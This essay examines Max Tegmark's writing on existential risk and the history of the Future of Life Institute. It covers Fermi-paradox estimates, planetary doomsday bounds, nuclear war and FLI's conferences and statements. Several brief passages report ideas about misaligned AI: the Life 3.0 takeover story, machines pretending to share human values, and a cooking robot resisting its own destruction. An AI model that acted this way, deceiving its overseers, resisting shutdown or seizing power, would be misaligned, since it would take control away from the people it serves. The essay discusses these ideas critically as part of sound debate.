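Tegmark's 1% chance of a singularity doesn't by itself imply that 1% of a year's income is the right amount to spend on research. Paying 1% of what you own is a fair price for removing a 1% chance of losing it all, but a singularity might go well, and research might not remove the danger. On the other hand, a catastrophe would destroy far more than one year's income. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which Tegmark doesn't estimate.

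### Are we alone?

Tegmark thinks the stakes are higher still because we are probably the only life in our Universe that has built telescopes. Part of his case is the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about where all the other civilisations are. Many other solar systems are billions of years older than ours, so if advanced civilisations were common, some would have had a huge head start. Tegmark doesn't believe that they are all keeping quiet. He argued in 2007 that as soon as one began to expand, the others could not safely ignore it.

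The book adds a quantitative argument, which *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) reconstructs:

1. We have very little idea how likely intelligent life is to arise around a given star, so we have very little idea how far apart civilisations are.
2. We should therefore treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. A typical distance between 10^30 and 10^31 metres is as likely as one between 10^22 and 10^23.
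3. We see no one else in our galaxy, which makes distances below about 10^21 metres unlikely.
4. The edge of our Universe is at about 10^27 metres. Only six orders of magnitude lie between the two, and there is no end of them beyond.

The nearest civilisation is therefore probably outside our Universe. This is consistent with the Level I argument that infinite space contains other civilisations, and even copies of us, at enormous distances.

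The chance of neighbours in our Universe depends too heavily on where the list of distances ends. If it ended at 10^40 metres, six of the nineteen remaining orders of magnitude would be inside our Universe, and the chance would be 32%. If it ended at 10^1000 metres, the chance would be 0.6%. Tegmark's estimate of the distance to the nearest copy of you, 10^(10^29) metres, is a natural endpoint, and it cuts the chance to about 6 in 10^29. It is strange to be so sure that we have no neighbours because we know almost nothing about how far away they are.

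Brian Lacki proposed a less extreme starting point in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016). It gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the exponent, rather than to each value of the exponent itself, so exponents from 10 to 100 are together as likely as those from 100 to 1,000. Applied to the same range of distances, this raises the chance of neighbours to about 0.4%, which is still small but more than 10^25 times the earlier figure, solely because we expressed our ignorance differently.

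*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* relies more on science. It combines the uncertainties about factors such as star formation, planets and the origin of life, and calculates a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe before taking into account that we have seen nobody else. Taking that into account raises the figure to between 39% and 85%, depending on which evidence is included. Tegmark may well be right that we are alone, but he is more confident than the evidence justifies.

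By the same calculation, our failure to detect other civilisations is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. The greatest uncertainty is about how life begins, so the silence mainly suggests that life rarely gets started, rather than that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

### Does life give the Universe meaning?

Tegmark wrote in 2007 that the vastness of the cosmos made him feel insignificant until he came to think that advanced life is very rare. If nobody else has telescopes, distant galaxies are beautiful only to us. Peter Forbes (2014), reviewing the book for *The Independent*, quotes its version of this idea: "our Universe does not give life meaning but life gives our Universe meaning". On this view, the universe would have no meaning if we died out.

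Rarity alone can't support this conclusion, because a thing can be unique and worthless. The argument also depends on the premise that meaning exists only where things matter to someone, which is a philosophical claim, not a result of cosmology. If that premise is right, meaning doesn't require telescopes, since creatures elsewhere that never look at the sky could still have lives that matter to them.

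The argument's implications for superintelligence are also unclear. Tegmark believes consciousness is the way information feels when being processed, and thinks superintelligent machines would probably be conscious. If so, machines that replaced us would not leave the Universe without meaning, and Tegmark would need a different objection to them, such as his concern that they might not keep our goals.

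### If copies of us survive elsewhere

Naff asked Tegmark why it would matter if a meteor wiped out civilisation here, when the book says that we exist many times over. Tegmark gave two answers. First, we don't know that there are copies of us, so we should take seriously even a small chance that all life will end forever. Second, if there are copies, they will make similar decisions to ours, so it matters that our way of thinking isn't self-destructive.

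The first answer is sensible, but it gets weaker as the case for a multiverse gets stronger, and Tegmark told Naff that he would bet a good deal of money on all four levels. The second is more puzzling, because nothing you do can affect a copy that far away. If you decide to be careful, you learn that your copies are probably careful too, but you haven't caused them to be. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives you an additional reason to be careful. Also, if every possible history happens somewhere, infinitely many civilisations survive and infinitely many perish, whatever we do. At most, we could say that careful thinking makes survival more common, and above Level I that claim faces the measure problem.

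Copies of us elsewhere don't make up for the people who die here. If an earthquake destroys one of two identical towns, the other town's survival doesn't reduce the number of dead. In the same way, extinction here would kill everyone on Earth and prevent all the lives that could have followed.

Copies of us elsewhere would make our extinction less of a loss to someone who cares mainly that human culture, or intelligence, exists somewhere. But even that person would lose something, because nobody from a region 10^(10^29) metres away, or from another quantum branch, could ever come here to start again. If we are alone in our Universe, our extinction could leave it without intelligent life for good.

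### Marketing science

Tegmark's remedy is to change what the public believes. Woit reports that the book ends with a call for "new science-advocacy organizations" that would use advertising, lobbying and focus groups. The passage is almost the same as one in *Scientific Concept*, another essay for Edge (Tegmark, 2011). In that essay, he complained that 39% of Americans thought astrology was scientific and 40% thought our species was less than 10,000 years old. He blamed scientists for relying on good arguments while companies and religious groups used professional marketing, and he compared this to fighting tanks with swords. He wrote that scientists should adopt the same tools without being dishonest.

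Tegmark wants to promote a "scientific lifestyle", which means basing decisions on good information and changing your mind when the facts contradict your views. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he applied the same approach to existential risk. He noted that horror films such as *The Day After* had taught people to fear nuclear weapons, and suggested that a film more realistic than *Terminator III* could do the same for AI.

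Forbes called the chapter's treatment of the risks "wise and bracing". Woit was scathing about the plea for advocacy. He thought Tegmark's idea of what counts as scientific differed from that of most scientists, and asked who the fringe group making pseudo-scientific claims really was. He also mocked a conference at a private beach resort, sponsored by a research institute Tegmark had helped to found. His question about credibility is reasonable, though the conference's location is irrelevant. A campaign for trust in science would be easy to attack if its leader were best known for the Level IV multiverse, even though Tegmark labels that idea controversial.

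A more serious problem is that the remedy doesn't fit the dangers very well. The 2011 essay is about astrology, creationism and poor schools, and doesn't mention extinction. People who understand science create nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI. Better public understanding might lead voters to demand more caution, but it wouldn't remove the military and commercial reasons for building these things. Tegmark's other suggestion to Muehlhauser addresses the dangers more directly. He proposed helping opinion leaders understand existential risks and helping more people who understand them become opinion leaders.

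## From early risk papers to the Future of Life Institute and Life 3.0

Tegmark had written about catastrophic risk before Chapter 13. Eight years before the book came out, he and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* about disasters that could destroy a planet. Its argument began with a particle collider.

### How often does nature destroy a planet?

When physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also set off vacuum decay, in which space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. According to a safety report, cosmic rays cause such collisions far more often than any collider,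 so if the collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed us long ago.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the extended version of the *Nature* paper, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that this reassurance is flawed because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to think about it would live in a region that had so far escaped it.

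For black holes and strangelets, they looked at places whose destruction would not have killed us. A planet that had collapsed would still pull on its neighbours, and astronomers can tell that this has happened to none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because we would see it only at the instant it reached us. Here they used the date at which the Earth formed:

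1. Suppose decay strikes any region of space at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts t years is then e^(−t/τ).
2. Take an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang.
3. Multiply each number by the chance that the region lasted until then. If τ is short, most of the surviving observers live on planets that formed early.
4. Compare the result with the Earth, which formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

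If τ were one billion years, a region would be e^4, or about 55, times more likely to last 5.1 billion years than 9.1 billion, so the Earth's late formation would be surprising. If τ were ten billion years, the ratio would be only about 1.5, and the Earth's formation date would be unremarkable. Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. The 99.9% bound implies at most about one sterilising event per billion years, or an annual risk of 10^-9. The Brookhaven report suggested that such disasters would happen naturally at least a thousand times more often than accelerators would cause them, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than 10^-12.

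The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the inference contained a fundamental error, because most catastrophes can't destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If a planet that formed 5.1 billion years after the Big Bang and one that formed at 9.1 billion years each need 4.6 billion years to produce astronomers, they have the same chance of surviving that long. Frequent asteroid strikes would destroy the same proportion of early and late planets, so we could infer nothing from the Earth's formation date about how frequent the strikes were.

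Kent was right about asteroids, strangelets and most of the other dangers. Vacuum decay is different because it would ruin a region before any planet formed there. The extended paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes in its first version and applies the argument from the Earth's formation date only to vacuum decay, so his main objection does not apply to the bound of one event per billion years.

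Kent also disputed the figure for accelerators. On cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report showed only that accelerators were ten times less dangerous than nature, which would give 10^-10 a year. Kent thought Tegmark and Bostrom would need to show that the probability of those assumptions being correct was much smaller than 10^-12. That seems too strict, because a 1% chance of a 10^-10 risk adds only 10^-12. The assumptions would have to be unlikely, but their probability could be far higher than 10^-12.

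His last complaint was that they had called a risk of 10^-12 "reassuringly small". If we count only the six billion people then alive, that risk amounts to about one expected death every 170 years. But the destruction of the Earth would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Tegmark's later work depends on how much that matters.

### Accidental nuclear war

Tegmark and Bostrom's bound does not cover dangers that we create with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, an essay for Edge, Tegmark (2009) compared the danger of such a war to cancer. You have less than a 1% chance of getting cancer in any one year, but a good chance of getting it if you live long enough.

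If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without war is 0.99, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. That leaves a 39.5% chance of war within fifty years. Tegmark guessed the chance was about 30% in his lifetime, which would be roughly 0.7% a year if he had fifty years in mind. He didn't derive the figure from anything, so it is best read as a statement of how worried he was.

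Tegmark cited a list of near misses as evidence. In January 1995, for example, Russian president Boris Yeltsin came within minutes of ordering a full nuclear strike because of a Norwegian research rocket. Tegmark also argued that the risk had grown since the Cold War. Each side had once been safe from a first strike because the other's missiles were too inaccurate to prevent retaliation. More accurate missiles and shorter flight times were eroding that safety, and leaders might have only 5 to 15 minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

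### The talk and the new institute

Tegmark tried out the themes of the last chapter in a lecture at Oxford seven months before the book appeared. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The future of life* (2013), the physics department and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute hosted the lecture on 10 June 2013. The institute said it would cover the afterglow of the Big Bang, how our Universe might end, and how humanity could survive. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Tegmark's talk at Oxford* noticed that Tegmark described a good singularity with robots that seem conscious but aren't aware of anything, a future he later came to see as a disaster.

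In *Life 3.0*, his second book, Tegmark (2017) describes how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about things unless he had seriously considered what he could do about them. On the book tour for *Our Mathematical Universe* that January, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discussed starting a non-profit. She insisted on a cheerful name. On 22 January they recruited the physicist Anthony Aguirre over dinner in Santa Cruz. The following week in London, Tegmark visited the AI company DeepMind, which Google had just bought for about $650 million, and left feeling that it might succeed. The next evening Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student at Harvard, became the fifth founder and at first coordinated the volunteers who ran FLI. FLI's *Our history*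 dates the founding to May 2014.

FLI's first project was a newspaper article that spring. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used a new Johnny Depp film to argue that people should take superintelligence seriously. Much of the argument, and some of the wording, came from Tegmark's 2013 essay for Edge. They added a comparison in which aliens send word that they will arrive in a few decades and humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. They also wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. They named four non-profits doing serious work on the problem, including FLI. The biographical note described Tegmark as a professor and author but didn't mention that he had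 co-founded FLI.

### Puerto Rico

FLI spent the rest of 2014 preparing a conference for leading AI researchers, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working", so the organisers drew up a list of research projects that people could start at once. They barred journalists, because he thought the press profited from making the disagreements look worse.

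The entrepreneur Elon Musk had agreed to consider funding the research, but in late December he had doubts. He feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless developers carry on while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark argued that the money would make the subject respectable and draw in more researchers. Musk then offered $5 million over three years and suggested doubling it.

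Nearly everyone at the conference signed an open letter endorsing safety research, and more than eight thousand people eventually added their names. The letter was mild, and Tegmark says its most alarming word was "pitfalls". About three hundred teams applied for a total of about $100 million in grants, and thirty-seven teams received funding. Musk's $10 million was a large sum for a field with almost no government funding, but Tegmark's proposal to spend 1% of GDP would have cost the United States about 17,000 times as much in a year.

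### A grade for humanity

Nuclear weapons remained one of Tegmark's main concerns. His *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes the world's arsenals as a single machine called STUPID, the "Spectacular Thermonuclear Unpredictable Population Incineration Device". One knob sets its explosive power, X, and another sets the chance, P, that it goes off in a given year.

Tegmark worried that AI would raise the probability of nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false alarm that American missiles were on their way and chose not to pass it on. A computer would have followed the protocol. Leaders might also trust a system's warning without being able to ask how it reached its conclusion, and they might find it easier to delegate the launch decision than to make it themselves.

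Tegmark then graded humanity on how it manages existential risk. He said we might deserve a B- if we care only about the next century or the next election, since we are muddling along and haven't died out. From a cosmic perspective, he could give no more than a D, because we are endangering billions of years of life.

The grade depends on comparing two lengths of time. With an annual risk of 1%, we would expect to last about a century, and with a risk of 0.01%, about 10,000 years. To expect a billion years, we would need an annual risk of about 10^-9, which is also the limit Tegmark and Bostrom had placed on cosmic disasters. By this measure, the danger we pose to ourselves could be millions of times greater than the danger from the cosmos. But the risk could change over time. If it stayed at 1% for a century and then almost vanished, we would have a 37% chance of reaching the long future.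 Those odds are still terrible, but they suggest that the priority is to get through a dangerous period.

Tegmark proposed that no country should have more than 200 nuclear weapons. Any more would hardly improve deterrence, and 200 might already be enough to cause a catastrophic drop in global temperatures. He wanted campaigners to stigmatise the modernisation of nuclear weapons as others had stigmatised smoking. This is close to the chapter's idea of using marketing for good causes.

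### What *Life 3.0* keeps and what it adds

*Life 3.0* came out in August 2017. In it, Tegmark repeats from the chapter his view that life could spread through the cosmos, his guess that we are alone in our Universe and his argument from physics that superintelligence is possible. The Mathematical Universe Hypothesis has almost no role in the book. In a footnote, he says that if reality is entirely mathematical, consciousness can't be beyond the reach of science.

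Tegmark writes in *Our Mathematical Universe* that life gives the Universe its meaning, but in *Life 3.0* he attributes that meaning to conscious beings. The difference matters if machines replace us, because he says that a cosmos run by unconscious "zombie" AI would be pointless, an outcome that conscious machines would at least avoid. His first wish for the future is to preserve consciousness, whether biological or artificial.

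The biggest change is that AI, one of several dangers in the chapter, is now the subject of a whole book. Tegmark defines life as anything that processes information, can keep its complexity and can replicate. He then divides it into three stages:

- **Life 1.0**, such as bacteria, gets both its body and its behaviour from evolution.
- **Life 2.0**, such as humans, can redesign its "software" by learning, for example, Spanish or law.
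- **Life 3.0** could redesign its hardware too. With our pacemakers and artificial knees, he puts us at about 2.1.

*The dangerous allure of advanced AI* is a 2018 review by the physicist Brian Keating, who objected that an electronic thermostat seemed to count as alive under this definition. But thermostats don't replicate. Keating recognised a formula from the first book, which had four levels of multiverse, and mostly liked the result, though he complained about the many plugs for FLI.

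*Life 3.0* also describes twelve possible futures, including one in which humans keep a superintelligence enslaved and one in which machines keep humans as if in a zoo. Two others, "conquerors" and "descendants", develop the chapter's comparison of machines with children. Tegmark is now more suspicious of the "descendants" future, because machines that appeared to share our values might only be pretending.

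This leads to the problem of goal alignment, which the chapter had mentioned only briefly. In the Science Friday interview *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), Tegmark divided it into getting machines to understand our goals, adopt them and keep them. Someone also has to decide whose goals the machines should have. A machine can be dangerous without malice because it is competent at pursuing its goal. If you tell a self-driving car to get you to the airport as fast as possible, you may arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, because the car did what you said and not what you meant. A robot whose only goal is to cook dinner will resist anyone who tries to destroy it, since it can't cook if it's destroyed.

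### Hanson's objection

*Life 3.0* opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company that has hidden how close it is to building general AI. One Friday morning they start Prometheus, an AI that is slightly worse than they are at designing AI systems but much faster. It finishes its first redesign within an hour. By nightfall it has reached version 10.0 and is earning money on a website for odd jobs, doubling the team's investment every eight hours. It later makes films, influences elections and takes over the world on the team's behalf.

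The economist Robin Hanson found this implausible. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, he argued that the story requires a single, simple design that makes a machine better at thinking in general, after which it can pick up any particular skill with little data or hardware. Students, by contrast, mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them. Technology also usually improves gradually, and the leading team is rarely far ahead. Tegmark argues that nobody could catch a team that found a fast enough way to improve, but Hanson replied that this doesn't make any team likely to find one.

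*Life 3.0* contains a partial answer. Tegmark calls the speed of such a takeover a major controversy, discusses slower versions with several competing AIs, and says we should be humble about how little we know. He also argues that some technologies are too dangerous for us to learn from our mistakes. We invented the fire extinguisher after fire, but we might not survive one accident with superintelligence. That argument supports early safety research even if the takeover takes decades. It doesn't show that a small team could take over in a weekend, and Hanson has the stronger argument on that point.

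Tegmark later described a very different race from the one in his story. He told Wiblin and Harris (2022) on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* that progress had come from feeding more data and computing power into "gigantic black boxes", and that this had proved so easy that every company was building its own. The secrecy and huge lead that the Omegas needed were missing. This doesn't settle how fast AI could advance once machines do most of the research.

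In *New Left Review*, Impett criticised *Life 3.0* for covering the Milky Way more than how machine learning works or its role in capitalism. Impett also doubted that a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since learned far more from text than Impett expected. The criticism about capitalism has held up better, since commercial competition is one of the main reasons companies find it hard to slow AI development.

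### Did the chapter foreshadow FLI?

Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* that he had worried since he was fourteen about technology growing faster than our wisdom, and decided to "sneak" a chapter about it into a book on physics. The 2009 nuclear essay supports his claim that the worry was old. But by his own account, he began planning an institute in January 2014, when the book was already on sale. He therefore didn't write the chapter with FLI in mind, though it expressed the concern that led to FLI, and the book tour gave him the occasion to act on that concern.

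Tegmark's accounts of the resolution don't quite agree. He told Wiblin and Harris that he made it on 1 January 2015 and that it led him to start FLI and hold the Puerto Rico conference. This can't be right, since FLI was then seven months old and the conference began the next day. The version in *Life 3.0* fits the other dates, but he wrote it three years later, after FLI had succeeded.

Earlier statements are better evidence of Tegmark's motives. When Muehlhauser asked in 2014 how to get more research done on existential risk, Tegmark said we needed to draw more attention to it and called organisations like MIRI "an invaluable step in this direction". In the 2015 nuclear paper, he wrote that the founders had created FLI to make humanity a better steward of its chance to let life flourish for billions of years. This mission is based on the chapter's argument about cosmic stakes.

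FLI's later work also has much in common with the chapter. According to its *About us* page, its mission covers AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, which are also the main dangers on the chapter's chart. In 2017 it gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine officer whom Tegmark wanted to be as famous as Justin Bieber. That November it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. The film resembles the realistic horror film that Tegmark suggested could teach people to fear AI.

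Tegmark says that FLI could set up its grant programme so quickly only because he and Aguirre had spent a decade running similar competitions at the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds physics research. The book's final chapter had called for advocacy groups to promote scientific thinking, but it had not proposed paying computer scientists to make AI safer.

### From safety research to a ban

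In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The principles set conditions on building superintelligence but don't oppose it. That August, Tegmark told Science Friday that we shouldn't try to stop technology and that he thought stopping it was impossible anyway. But he supported a treaty against autonomous weapons, so he already accepted that some technologies should be banned.

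By 2022 he was more worried. He told Wiblin and Harris that AI was following the worst path he had imagined, because powerful systems had arrived early and nobody understood how they worked. He found it hard to picture humanity agreeing to pause and make them safe. Less than nine months later, in March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking for such a pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. FLI's June 2024 position statement again discussed pausing advanced AI, along with the danger of concentrating power.

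In October 2025 FLI went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Aguirre is now FLI's president and chief executive, and Tegmark is its chair. The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled Tegmark in January as a physicist who had appealed to both the pope and Elon Musk about AI safety.
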